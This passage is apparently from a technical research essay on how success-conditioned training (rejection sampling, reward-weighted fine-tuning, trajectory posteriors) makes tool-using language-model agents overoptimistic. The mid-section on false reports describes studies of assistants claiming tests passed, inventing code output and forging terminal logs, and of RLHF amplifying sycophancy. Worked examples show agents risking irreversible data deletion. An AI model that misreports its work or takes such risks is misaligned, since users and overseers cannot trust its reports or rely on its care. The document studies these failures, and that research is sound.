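The base model's average reward is 0.1 on the left and 0.05 on the right. But at β = 0.1, the setting used in most of their experiments, the theorem gives the right branch a value of 0.70. If the base model goes each way half the time, the optimal policy goes right 99.8% of the time. Its average reward is 0.997, because it also writes the good ending almost every time it goes right.

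Now suppose a random draw outside the model picks the ending, with the same 5% chance. The trajectory posterior is unchanged, but a policy that copies the posterior's branch probabilities now earns about 0.05, half of what it would get by always going left. The fixed-dynamics optimum goes right only 38% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues use the example to criticize an earlier method, controlled decoding, which scores each token by the average reward the base model would earn if it continued from there. As β shrinks, controlled decoding always goes left and gets a reward of 0.1 when it could have had 1. So averaging over the model's own future choices is too pessimistic. The optimism bias comes from taking a soft maximum over outcomes that the environment determines.

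### Easy and hard prompts

The model does not write the prompt, so chance could still enter there. Standard KL-regularized training handles this by drawing prompts from a fixed collection and giving each prompt c its own posterior, with its own normalizing constant Z(c). A prompt on which the model does badly therefore keeps its full share of the collection. *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) uses the same structure, with one normalized target per context and an average over a given distribution of contexts.

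Applying Bayes' rule to the prompt and the answer together makes each prompt's share proportional to its original share times Z(c), so prompts that tend to lead to high rewards become more common. If two prompts are equally common and the base model passes one 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, conditioning on a pass makes the easier prompt 90% of the data. The trajectory posterior distorts the starting state in control in the same way.

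An unfinished technical note, Adaptive Agents' *Stochastic Blahut Arimoto for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, proposes a procedure that has this problem. The procedure draws whole strings from a model, accepts each with a probability that rises exponentially with its reward, fine-tunes the model on the accepted strings, and repeats. Each round shifts the model only slightly toward higher reward, which keeps the acceptance rate high, and the shifts add up over the rounds. The note points out that this biases the model, because users do not write their prompts to suit the reward function.

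The harm depends on how well the model learns the joint posterior. For each prompt, the joint posterior still has the correct distribution over answers, so a model that learned it perfectly would answer every prompt as it should. Its skewed distribution over prompts would matter only if it had to write prompts itself. But real models learn from finite data, and a tilted dataset may contain very little about hard problems.

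*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this in MetaMathQA, a popular set of synthetic training data. MetaMathQA's makers sampled the same number of answers to each problem and kept the correct ones, which amounts to sampling from the joint posterior given a pass. The hardest of five difficulty levels had the most problems in the original competition set but supplied only 10.5% of the accepted answers. For 51.1% of those hardest problems, the dataset had no new answer.

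Their remedy is to keep sampling until every problem has the same number of correct answers, with a cap on attempts. That restores equal shares, which is what conditioning on each prompt separately would give. A second version deliberately collects more answers for harder problems. Models trained on the new data did better than models trained on a similar amount of ordinary filtered data. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a scheme that needs less sampling. It makes a few attempts at every problem, then makes more at those still unsolved, for example 10 more and later 100 more.

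The same difference appears between taking the logarithm after averaging over prompts and taking it before. Maximizing the log of the average success rate gives a one-point improvement equal credit on any prompt. Maximizing the average of the logs divides that credit by the prompt's current success rate, so an improvement on the 10% prompt counts nine times as much as one on the 90% prompt. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases a training method on the second objective and shows that ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes only a first-order approximation to it.

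### When the same answer can get different scores

The proof above assumes that the text determines the reward. But two raters may disagree about the same answer, or the best answer may depend on something the user left out. The score is then still random after the last token, which adds one step of environmental chance, so the bias can come back.

Suppose a user asks how to install a program without naming an operating system, and half the users who ask this have Windows and half have a Mac. The base model is equally likely to write either of two replies. One covers both systems at some length and scores 0.6 with every user. The other covers only Windows and scores 1 with Windows users and 0 with Mac users. At β = 0.1, the two ways of handling the uncertainty give very different policies.

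| | Covers both | Windows only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Log-mean-exp of the score | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Probability after exponentiating the average score | 73% | 27% |
| Probability after averaging the exponentiated scores | 4% | 96% |

The last row shows the result of conditioning on success. It favors the Windows-only reply because the probability that the user has Windows, given that reply and a success, is about 99.995%. The third row shows the optimum of the KL-regularized objective, which includes the average reward.

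In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive the general version. When an answer's score is random, Bayesian conditioning replaces it with its log-mean-exp, β log E[exp(r/β)]. They observe that in RLHF the randomness is in the reward, not the transitions. To stop a policy from exploiting errors in the reward model, they recommend flipping the signs to get −β log E[exp(−r/β)]. This formula would value the Windows-only reply at 0.07.

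A fixed reward model avoids the optimism because it gives each text only one score to exponentiate, so the posterior and the optimum agree again. If that score is the average, the result is the 73/27 split. It may well not be, since reward models usually learn from comparisons. In this example, Windows users would prefer one reply and Mac users the other, so the comparisons would come out even and a reward model fitted to them would score the replies equally. The policy would then stay at 50/50. This would be an error in the reward, not a result of assuming that the user has Windows.

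If a developer uses the noisy scores directly, the result depends on the algorithm. Reinforcement learning that averages over many scored samples optimizes toward the third row of the table. A filter that draws one noisy score for each draft and accepts the draft with probability exp((score − 1)/β) produces the last row. So rejection sampling with a random scorer can be optimistic even without tools.

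### False reports of success

A model with no tools may tell a user that "the tests passed" when no test ran. The sentence is the model's own output, though it resembles what an agent would say if it expected good luck from its environment. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes several conversations in which a chatbot presented invented output as the result of running code, and a similar one in which the chatbot confirmed that it had set a reminder.

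Training for approval can make such sentences more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a formula for how the KL-regularized optimum changes the frequency of any behavior. Let g(x) be 1 if an answer shows the behavior and 0 if not. Then, in the notation used here,

change in frequency = Cov(g(x), exp(r(x)/β)) / Z

where the covariance is over answers from the base model. The behavior becomes more common exactly when it tends to go with a high exponentiated reward. Their application is sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but the formula holds for false reports too.

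Suppose that in 5% of its answers the base model falsely claims that the tests passed, and in the rest it admits that it could not run them. A scorer that sees only the text gives the false claim a score of 1 and the admission 0.5. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy makes the false claim 89% of the time. If the scorer can check whether any test ran and gives the false claim 0, the rate drops to about 0.04%.

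Correcting the reward therefore solves the problem, but it would not help with the lottery ticket, where the rewards were already correct. In the false-report case, the posterior raises only the probability of some words, and the trained model does write those words with that probability. Shapira and colleagues likewise trace sycophancy to the learned reward, since optimization can amplify a bias in the reward but does not create one.

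A scorer that sees only the answer has trouble telling whether the model worked carefully or only claimed to. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, to factor 6,340,427 by carrying out a simple algorithm exactly as written, and then to say whether it had skipped any steps. In its reasoning, the model used heuristic checks to reach an answer instead of following the algorithm. A reward based only on the final text would favor a report that the model had followed every step.

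Agents with tools also make false reports. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) counts 86 incidents in which coding assistants claimed to have done or investigated something without evidence that they had, and 53 in which they forged evidence such as terminal logs. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested this more directly with 1,024 tasks that required a tool call and always returned an unusable result. In 14.1% of responses, the model either asserted a value that the tool's output could not support or declined with an invented excuse. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error, but as high as 45.3% when it reported success and returned a corrupted, empty or otherwise useless value.

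These failures are serious, but they are not evidence of distorted dynamics, because the model misreported tool output that was already in the transcript. An agent with optimism bias could report every tool result accurately and still choose its next call as though an unlikely result were probable. The benchmark also tests finished models, so it cannot show how much of the behavior came from reward training.

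## When does conditioning on success make a tool-using agent expect good luck?

Conditioning on success makes an agent expect good luck when it cannot tell in advance what a tool will return and the possible results differ in value by a noticeable amount relative to β. Whether this false expectation also changes the agent's actions depends on its alternatives. These conclusions come from algebra, and the numerical examples below are calculations about invented tools, not measurements of real agents.

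### Which parts of a run the agent controls

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, describe tool use in a way that separates the agent from its environment. A run starts with a prompt. In round h, the agent reads the history s_h and writes a message a_h, usually some reasoning followed by a tool call, such as Python code. The environment returns an observation o_h, which joins the history. This repeats until the agent writes its final message in round H. Each message contains many tokens, but treating it as a single action loses nothing because the environment adds no randomness while the model is writing.

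Given the prompt, a policy π produces a run with probability

p_π(τ) = Π π(a_h | s_h) × Π P(o_h | s_h, a_h)

where P is the dynamics, here the true probability of each tool result. Training can change only the first product, while the trajectory posterior reweights both.

Conditioning on success can make a tool-using agent expect good luck only when the tool's output is random given the history. Xiong and colleagues mostly study mathematics problems, where the model writes code and an interpreter runs it. The history fixes the output, so there is no luck for the posterior to exaggerate. The same is true of a calculator or a file that nobody else is editing. Xiong and colleagues contrast this with a conversation in which a person or another language model supplies the observations. Tool outputs are also random when a server sometimes times out or a price can change between a lookup and a purchase.

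### Two parts of the divergence

The KL-regularized objective equals β log Z − β KL(p_π‖q), where q is the trajectory posterior. The best policy is therefore the one whose runs diverge least from q. Any distribution over runs factors into probabilities for messages and probabilities for tool results, so we can write q(a | s) and q(o | s, a) for the factors of q. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

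KL(p_π‖q) = E[Σ KL(π(· | s_h) ‖ q(· | s_h))] + E[Σ KL(P(· | s_h, a_h) ‖ q(· | s_h, a_h))]

Both averages are taken over what π does in the real environment. The first, the action part, measures how far the agent's choices are from the posterior's. The second, the tool-result part, measures how far the real tools' results are from the luckier results in the posterior.

If every tool is deterministic, the tool-result part is zero, and an agent that copies q(a | s) matches the posterior exactly. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, prove the same equality for general decision problems with deterministic dynamics.

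With random tools, no policy can change P, but a policy does decide which calls to make. Let W be the value that the optimistic backup gives to the state after a result arrives. Substituting the posterior's formula for q(o | s, a) shows what one call adds to the tool-result part:

KL(P‖q) = log E[exp(W/β)] − E[W]/β

This is how much the log-mean-exp exceeds the plain average, in units of β. The optimal policy under fixed dynamics has some mismatch in its actions because it avoids tool calls where this excess is large.

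Xiong and colleagues derive that optimum for messages and tool results. In their Proposition 1 the value Q of the last message is its reward. For every earlier message, with β in place of their symbol,

Q(s_h, a_h) = E_o[V(s_{h+1})]

V(s_h) = β log E_π0[exp(Q(s_h, a_h)/β)]

and the best policy multiplies the base probability of each message by exp((Q − V)/β). These are the fixed-dynamics equations from control, applied to an agent whose actions are whole messages.

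The trajectory posterior differs only in the first equation, where it has a log-mean-exp over tool results instead of the plain average.

The two fixed-dynamics equations also break down the reward of any run under the optimal policy:

r(τ) = V(s_1) + β Σ log(π(a_h | s_h)/π0(a_h | s_h)) + Σ (V(s_{h+1}) − E_o[V(s_{h+1})])

The last sum measures luck. It adds up how far each tool result beat the average for that call, and it averages zero over real runs. Xiong and colleagues show that, with probability at least 0.9, its size is at most four times the square root of the summed variances. They also warn that a preference-training loss that omits it is biased when observations are random. The corresponding identity for the trajectory posterior is r(τ) = β log Z + β log(q(τ)/p_π0(τ)). It has no separate term for luck, so a fortunate tool result raises a run's probability just as a good decision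 does.

### A fast tool and a safe tool

Suppose an agent can update a record with either of two database tools. The fast tool works with probability 0.6, which gives a reward of 3, and otherwise damages the record, which gives a reward of −10. The safe tool always gives a reward of 1. Let β be 1, and let the base model choose each tool half the time.

The trajectory posterior gives the fast tool a weight of 0.6 × e^3 + 0.4 × e^−10 = 12.05 and the safe tool a weight of e^1 = 2.72, so it picks the fast tool 82% of the time. But the fast tool's average reward is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.2. The fixed-dynamics optimum uses this average, so it gives the fast tool a weight of e^−2.2 = 0.11 against 2.72 for the safe tool, and picks the fast tool 4% of the time. The table compares these two policies with the base model, all running with the real tools.

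| | Base model | Posterior's action probabilities | Fixed-dynamics optimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of choosing the fast tool | 50% | 82% | 4% |
| True average reward | −0.60 | −1.61 | 0.87 |
| Action part of the divergence | 0.25 | 0 | 1.47 |
| Tool-result part | 2.34 | 3.83 | 0.18 |
| Total divergence from the posterior | 2.60 | 3.83 | 1.65 |

An agent that copies the posterior's choices perfectly reduces the action part to zero, yet its runs are further from the posterior than the base model's. It keeps calling the fast tool, which fails about 1.5 times in a million in the posterior but 40% of the time in reality. The average reward is 2.63 over runs in the posterior, but the agent gets −1.61. More accurate inference would not help, since every number in that column comes from exact inference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this optimism an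 artifact of exact inference in the model.

For the fixed-dynamics optimum, the luck term is the difference between the reward the agent gets and the reward it could expect when it acted. If its rare call to the fast tool works, the reward is 3. The expected reward of that call was −2.2, so the luck term is 5.2.

Changing how much reward a failure loses affects the two solutions very differently. In the first row of the next table, the agent can recover from a failed fast call by using the safe tool, for a net reward of 0.5. The percentages are the chance of choosing the fast tool first.

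| Reward after a failed fast call | Posterior, β = 1 | Fixed-dynamics optimum, β = 1 | Posterior, β = 10 | Fixed-dynamics optimum, β = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 82% | 73% | 53% | 52% |
| −10 | 82% | 4% | 46% | 42% |
| −1000 | 82% | practically 0 | 42% | practically 0 |

At β = 1, the posterior barely depends on how bad a failure is. Lowering the reward for failure from −10 to −1000 changes the posterior by about two parts in ten million, but reduces the true average reward of acting on it from −1.61 to about −325. A larger β brings the two solutions close together if the worst loss is about the size of β, but not if the loss is a hundred times β.

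### Pass/fail rewards confuse luck with skill

Many agent training runs record only whether the task succeeded. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, then for a single decision the posterior multiplies an action's base probability by something proportional to 1 + p(e^{1/β} − 1), where p is the action's probability of passing. This factor increases with p, so conditioning ranks actions correctly by their chance of success, although it may separate them less sharply than the fixed-dynamics optimum.

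The ranking can go wrong over several steps. Suppose an agent chooses between two services. One works half the time, whatever the agent sends. The other accepts two request formats, one that always works and one that never does, and the base model picks a format at random. The base model succeeds half the time with either service, so the posterior gives each service a probability of 50%.

The two-format service is better for a trained agent because the agent can learn to send the right format but can't improve a coin flip. At β = 0.2, where a pass counts as 5 after dividing by β, the two-format service has a value of 0.86 under the fixed-dynamics optimum, and the coin flip has a value of 0.50. An agent following that optimum chooses the two-format service 86% of the time and passes 92% of the time overall, counting occasional wrong formats. An agent that acts on the posterior passes 75% of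 the time.

The posterior stays tied at every β because both services have weight (e^{1/β} + 1)/2. Conditioning counts how many of the base model's runs succeed, regardless of what caused the success. The fixed-dynamics optimum, by contrast, favors the two-format service more as β falls, choosing it 99.99% of the time at β = 0.05.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a closely related card game. In each of three rounds, a player picks a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, and a heart in the first round gives a 50% chance of winning regardless of later picks. Any other sequence loses. Random players who start with a diamond win a quarter of the time, while those who start with a heart win half the time. A model trained on random players and then conditioned on winning therefore starts with a heart two thirds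 of the time. If it starts with a diamond, it picks diamonds in both remaining rounds and always wins.

They describe such an agent as overly conservative, since it chooses as if its later moves will be worse than they are. It could also be said to rely too much on a coin flip. Both descriptions fit because the agent misjudges luck relative to its own future skill. Karwowski and Douglas call the mismatch "incoherence". They explain that conditioning finds the action that leads to success if later choices come from the prior. An agent that will use the conditioned policy at every step should instead look for the action that leads to success given its own later choices.

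Incoherence can also arise with deterministic dynamics. In their mountain race, a runner chooses between a forest trail that earns the reward with probability 3/4 whichever way the runner later turns, and a ridge trail where one turn always earns it and the other never does. The runner's choices determine where the race ends, and only the reward there involves chance. If the prior makes both options equally likely at each choice, conditioning on the reward gives the ridge a probability of 40%.

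If we treat the log of each ending's success probability as an ordinary reward, 40% is also the correct KL-regularized answer at β = 1. Always making the right turn on the ridge incurs a penalty of log 2, which is more than the log(4/3) of reward lost in the forest. This kind of caution comes from the penalty and fades as β shrinks. Karwowski and Douglas prove that repeatedly conditioning a policy on its own behavior is equivalent to lowering β when the dynamics are deterministic, but not when they are random. In their small counterexample, the two procedures give one action probabilities of 25/61 and 7/17, or 41.0% and 41.2%, so the difference can be small.

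A pass/fail reward limits the damage, because an agent that acts on the posterior never passes less often than the base model. At each step, the posterior shifts probability toward actions from which the base model passes more often. If later choices still come from the base model, this shift cannot lower the chance of a pass, and improving those later choices in the same way can only raise it further. In the two-service example, the agent therefore improves on the base model's 50%, but by less than it could.

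When rewards can take more than two values, conditioning can lower the average reward. In the database example, it lowers the average from −0.60 to −1.61. This contradicts Karwowski and Douglas's claim that conditioning improves average reward at every round, including under random dynamics. Conditioning is guaranteed to raise the average of exp(reward/β), not the average reward. For a pass/fail reward, the average of exp(reward/β) rises exactly when the chance of a pass does.

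### Twenty calls in a row

Small distortions at each call can add up to a large one over a run. Suppose a task needs 20 tool calls, each of which works independently 90% of the time, and one failure ruins the task. The chance that all 20 work is 0.9^20, or 12%. If the reward for passing, divided by β, is 5, conditioning multiplies the odds of a pass by e^5, about 148, and raises the forecast chance of passing to 95%.

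The forecast for any single call doesn't look very suspicious. The posterior gives the first call a 99.5% chance of working instead of 90%, and after nineteen successes it gives the last call 99.9%. Each call's forecast is about ten points above the tool's real success rate, but the forecast for the whole task is 83 points too high.

The optimism is limited even as tasks get longer. Each additional call reduces the log of the true success probability by log(1/0.9) = 0.105, and the posterior can offset only about 5 in total. At 40 calls, the posterior probability of success is 69%, while the true probability is 1.5%. The posterior probability falls below 50% beyond roughly 47 calls, and at 60 calls it is 21%, against a true 0.2%.

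If the agent has no alternative to the 20 calls, the false forecast does no harm by itself. It can do harm if the agent could instead hand the task to a person for a guaranteed reward of 0.5. Suppose the base model chooses each option half the time. The 20-call plan has an average reward of 0.12, and under the fixed-dynamics optimum the agent attempts it 13% of the time. The optimistic backup values the plan at 0.59, more than handing over, so under the posterior the agent attempts it 61% of the time. Its true average reward is then 0.27, compared with 0.31 under the base model and 0.45 under the fixed-dynamics optimum.

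### What makes the bias large or small

Several features of the environment and of the reward set the size of the bias. They follow from the formulas and overlap in practice.

Conditioning on success makes an agent expect good luck only when randomness affects something the agent cares about. If a search engine returns the same ten pages in a different order each time and the agent reads all ten, every order has the same value, so conditioning doesn't change their probabilities. But if a payment service rejects one valid request in ten, and a rejection makes success less likely, conditioning lowers the probability of rejection. *What type of inference is planning?* provides some experimental evidence on this condition from tests without language models, using 5,000 small synthetic planning problems with an all-or-nothing reward at the end. Ordinary conditioning made good choices when the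 dynamics were nearly deterministic. When they were highly random, a planning method designed to account for later decisions outperformed every other type of inference in the comparison.

A deterministic tool's result is still uncertain to an agent that cannot see what determines it. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment with over 300 tools, including simulated apps for shopping, flights and stock trading. One number, the random seed, fixes both the starting state and every later tool failure. Anyone who knew the seed could predict each result exactly, but the agent does not know it, so the trajectory posterior will favor lucky seeds just as it favors lucky coin flips.

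Li and colleagues give the example of a shopping cart that already contains an item from an earlier session. An agent that adds the requested goods and checks out without looking will buy the old item too. Suppose the cart is empty 70% of the time, a correct order has a reward of 1, and checking the cart first guarantees a correct order but reduces the reward by 0.1. With β = 0.2 and an even prior, the fixed-dynamics optimum checks 73% of the time and the posterior 46%. In general, if skipping the check succeeds with probability p, checking gives a higher average reward whenever it reduces the reward by less than 1 − p, but the posterior favors checking only when the reduction is less than about β log(1/p). Here those thresholds are 0.30 and 0.07. The agents that Li and colleagues tested often skipped such checks, though this alone does not show that conditioning was the cause.

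Hidden information can also produce false confidence without any reward. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, an expert trader knows whether a stock is about to rise or fall, and always profits. A model learns from records that show the trades and profits but not what the expert knew. It then predicts a profit whether it buys or sells, because every trade in its data made one. A tool-using model could make a similar error if it learned from logs of engineers who ran a risky command only after checking a dashboard, and the logs omitted the dashboard. This error is in the model's learned predictions, so the trajectory posterior would start from a prior that was already too optimistic.

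The spread of outcomes matters only relative to β, so conditioning can be a safe way to model a tool in one task but not in another. At β = 0.2, a slow server response that lowers the reward by 0.01 causes almost no bias, but one that makes the agent miss a deadline and lose a reward of 1 can cause a large bias.

The errors do the most harm when losses are severe. Suppose a cleanup script has a small chance of deleting a company's live data. As with the fast database tool, once that loss is many times β, making it larger has almost no effect on the posterior, but an agent that runs the script still risks the full loss.

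Irreversible actions make the bias worse because the agent can't recover from a failure. It can repeat a failed database query, but it can't unsend an email. In the 20-call task, allowing one retry per call raises the true chance of finishing from 12% to 82%, if retries fail independently. The posterior's forecast rises to 99.9%. The gap shrinks from 83 points to 18 because retries raise the true chance much more than the forecast. Retries would help little if the failures had a lasting hidden cause, such as an expired password.

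The last condition is whether the agent fixes its plan before the results arrive. Suppose a download comes in one of two file formats with equal probability, and the agent needs the matching program to open it. In the trajectory posterior with a pass worth 5β, the program matches the file 99.3% of the time. An agent that waits for the download and then follows the posterior succeeds that often. But if it samples a complete successful run in advance and copies the calls into a script, the script uses the program that matched the imagined download, which works on the real one half the time. Sending the download and open calls in one batch causes the same problem. Murphy points out that a fixed sequence of actions is enough when the dynamics are deterministic, because the agent can work out every later state in advance, but that random dynamics require a policy that can respond to what happens.

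A planner can also make the opposite error, assuming that it won't be able to react later when in fact it will. *What type of inference is planning?* tests this in an environment where the agent can give up reward to reduce how much it will need to react. A planner that accounted for its ability to react left that need at its maximum and earned a reward of 1. Another planner revised its plan after every step but evaluated each plan as a fixed sequence of actions. It gave up reward to reduce the need to react and earned 0.33.

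## Which training methods for agents avoid the bias?

Plain policy-gradient reinforcement learning on real tool calls avoids the bias, but fine-tuning a model on runs selected for high reward does not. Preference training on pairs of whole runs makes a related error that can favor either recklessness or caution. The difference comes from how each method averages over tool results, so leaving those results out of the loss, now common practice, isn't enough by itself to avoid the bias.

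We can test training methods on the database example from the previous section, where the fast tool earns 3 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and the safe tool always earns 1. With β = 1 and a base model that picks each tool half the time, the fixed-dynamics optimum picks the fast tool 4% of the time, and the trajectory posterior picks it 82% of the time.

### Policy gradients on real runs

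A policy-gradient method lets the current policy act, scores the resulting runs, and adjusts the weights so that actions from better-than-average runs become more likely. PPO (proximal policy optimization) compares each run with a learned estimate of the average return and limits the size of each update. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) runs the same prompt several times and compares each run with the group's average.

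The KL penalty compares the trained policy's runs with the base model's in the same environment. The tools' probabilities are the same for both, so they cancel, as in the derivation of the fixed-dynamics objective, leaving E[Σ log(π(a_h | s_h)/π0(a_h | s_h))]. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani et al., 2024) proves this for agents in random environments. Average reward minus a KL penalty on the agent's own tokens is therefore the fixed-dynamics objective.

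The gradient has no term for the tools either, because their probabilities don't depend on the model's weights:

∇J = E[(R − β Σ log(π(a_h | s_h)/π0(a_h | s_h))) × Σ ∇ log π(a_h | s_h)]

The expectation is over real tool results, and the reward R enters linearly. In the database example, the 60% of fast calls that succeed raise the probability of choosing the fast tool in proportion to 3, and the 40% that fail lower it in proportion to 10. A lucky run still reinforces the fast tool too much, but failed runs offset this at the true failure rate. With enough runs, the update follows the average reward of −2.2.

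Practical algorithms depart from this formula in ways that have little to do with luck. GRPO, for example, adds the KL term directly to the loss, which ignores how an action changes the penalty at later steps. But GRPO also usually divides each run's advantage (its reward minus the group average) by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can make an agent reckless.

Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation can train an agent to prefer a risky action with a lower average reward. Subtracting the group average without this division avoids the problem. Suppose a cleanup script gets a reward of 1, except that one time in a thousand it deletes live data and gets −10,000. Checking first always gets 0.9. If half of a group of 16 runs make each choice, more than 99% of such groups contain no disaster. In those groups, each script run gets an advantage of +1 and each careful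 run −1. In a group with one disaster, the disastrous run gets −3.87 and every other run gets +0.26. The average update therefore favors the script, although its average reward is about −9. A larger loss would not change this, because a single outlier among 16 runs can never get an advantage below −√15.

Pass/fail rewards avoid the problem because every failure gets the same reward. The expected update for a prompt is then a positive multiple of the gradient of its pass rate.

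### Keeping tool results out of the loss

The transcript of a run is one string of tokens, and training code written for ordinary text computes a loss on all of them. Loss masking multiplies the loss by 1 on tokens the model wrote and by 0 on tokens a tool returned. The model still reads the tool results, but training does not directly adjust the probability it gives them. Masking therefore implements the gradient formula, which has no term for tool results.

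Without a mask, the policy-gradient loss treats each tool result as an action. It raises the model's probability for results that appeared in winning runs and lowers it for results that appeared in losing ones. In the database example, the model would learn to predict that the fast tool succeeds, even though the real tool would still fail 40% of the time. This error starts in the model's predictions, but it can affect the agent's choices because the same weights produce both.

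*ReToolSQL* gives other reasons for masking. Without masking, its database agent would learn to reproduce rows from particular databases, and tokens the agent never chose would corrupt the gradient. The paper also masks tool results in the importance ratio, which compares a token's probability under the new and old policies. The correct ratio for a tool's token is 1, because updating the model does not change the tool.

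Tool results can also distort the KL estimate. Suppose training has raised the model's log-probability for each retrieved token by an average of 0.01. A 1,000-token page then adds 10 to the estimated divergence, even though the search engine is unchanged. If the KL penalty is part of the reward, the agent loses reward for reading long pages.

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of masking. They used PPO to train the base model Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, rewarding answers that exactly matched the reference. Across seven question-answering datasets, the model averaged 0.431 when trained with masking and 0.343 when trained without it. Masking raised the score on every dataset, by 0.061 to 0.128.

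This is good evidence that masking improves training, though it comes from only one model and one algorithm. It isn't evidence about optimism bias, because the retriever and its copy of Wikipedia were fixed. The same query always returned the same passages, so there was no randomness for the agent to be overoptimistic about.

Recent work still uses masking. *PiCA* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trains search agents using PPO with masked search results and β = 0.001. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO with masking and retrieves live results from Google. The optimum a method aims for matters a lot when β is as small as 0.001, because the optimistic backup would then value a one-in-a-million chance of a reward of 1 at about 0.986.

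Masks can also fail without anyone noticing. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a bug with the Qwen3.5 models, whose chat template lacks the markers that a popular training library uses to find the model's own tokens. Turning on masking then either raises an error or trains on no tokens, while the loss curve can still look plausible. Verma recommends checking that the mask leaves some tokens to train on and reading one decoded example with the mask overlaid.

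*ECHO* (2026) applies the policy gradient only to the agent's tokens and adds a prediction loss on tool results from the agent's own runs. Because the prediction loss ignores reward, successful and failed runs count equally, and the best prediction is the tool's true behavior. Agents can therefore train on tool results without learning the optimism bias, as long as reward does not weight those results in the loss.

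Training on tool results as well as actions has had mixed benefits so far. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 50,000 terminal runs, applying the loss either to actions alone or to actions and tool results, and then gave both versions the same GRPO training. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks, including tool results raised the 4-billion-parameter model's single-attempt success rate from 5.6% to 7.2%. It lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's rate from 12.3% to 11.0%, but raised the share of tasks that model solved at least once in 16 attempts from 23.6% to 27.0%. Training on actions alone also left the models worse than their base models at predicting terminal output. If a developer had selected the runs for success, though, the loss on tool results would have taught the model that tools are more reliable than they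 are.

### Fine-tuning on selected runs

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning collects runs from a model, keeps the successful ones, and trains the model to imitate them. Reward-weighted fine-tuning keeps every run but multiplies its loss by exp(R/β). Both use real tools and can mask the tool results from the loss, but they still favor runs in which the tools happened to return good results.

Weighting the base model's runs by exp(R/β) turns their distribution into the trajectory posterior q. With tool results masked, training minimizes

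−E_q[Σ log π(a_h | s_h)]

For any history s, the best π(· | s) matches how often each action occurs in the weighted runs that pass through s, which is q(a | s), the posterior's action probability. Masking prevents the model from also learning q(o | s, a), the posterior's lucky tool results, but those results have already determined which actions are common in the data.

In 1,000 base-model runs of the database example, the 300 fast successes have a combined weight of 6,026, the 500 safe runs have 1,359, and the 200 fast failures have 0.009. The model therefore learns to pick the fast tool 82% of the time.

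Collecting fresh runs from the trained model and repeating the procedure makes the bias worse. Each round multiplies the odds of the fast tool by 12.05/2.72, or 4.4, so the model picks it 95% of the time after two rounds and 99% after three. The data includes failures from real runs, but the exponential weights give them almost no influence.

*DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method of this kind for multi-turn tasks and proves that the method's target is the optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning. The proof optimizes over all distributions of runs, which gives the trajectory posterior q. The paper then replaces KL(p_π‖q), which reinforcement learning minimizes, with KL(q‖p_π), which fine-tuning can minimize using stored runs. The two divergences have the same optimum if some policy can produce q exactly.

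This condition is reasonable in their experiments because the environment adds no randomness: the model answers a question and, if it is wrong, receives a fixed message asking it to try again. With random tools, no network, however large, could satisfy the condition, because q requires the tools themselves to behave differently.

Mu and colleagues also prove that the two divergences nearly agree when the policy's distribution over runs is close to q. This result does not help in the database example, where every policy's distribution is at least 0.33 away from q in total variation (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event).

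In practice, they train only on the final message of each run, because the earlier messages are wrong answers. No tool result follows the final message, so the posterior and the fixed-dynamics optimum give the same distribution for that message, given the run so far. Training only on final messages would therefore avoid optimism even if tool results were random, but it would not directly train the agent on which tools to call.

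A plain success filter behaves differently from exponential weights. Suppose a developer keeps every database run with a positive reward. That leaves 300 fast runs and 500 safe ones, so the model picks the fast tool 38% of the time, less than the base model does. After three rounds the figure is 18%, and it keeps falling toward zero. But if the developer kept only the highest-scoring runs, only the 300 fast successes would remain, and the model would pick the fast tool every time.

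Repeated success filtering also fixes the two-service example from the previous section, in which one service is a coin flip and the other always works if the agent sends the right one of two formats. After one round, the agent is still equally likely to choose either service, but it has learned the right format. It then chooses the two-format service 67% of the time after two rounds and 80% after three. A pass/fail filter weights each action by its true pass rate under the current policy, so later rounds reflect what the agent has learned.

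Methods that use exponential weights can avoid the bias by averaging over tool results before exponentiating, which is the idea behind critic-weighted updates. Return-conditioned training gives the model each run's score as an input and later asks for a high one, so it can also mistake lucky tool results for good actions.

Experiments with real agents have not yet shown how large this effect is. In the comparison by Ye and colleagues, rejection sampling with a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 33.9% on five question-answering datasets, against 38.2% for Search-R1's reinforcement learning. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 24.6% and 31.1%. Optimism could contribute to the gap, but so could many other factors, including that reinforcement learning also learns from failures. A direct test would give the tools known failure rates, fine-tune an agent on selected runs, and count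 how often it then chooses the unreliable tool.

### Preference training on whole runs

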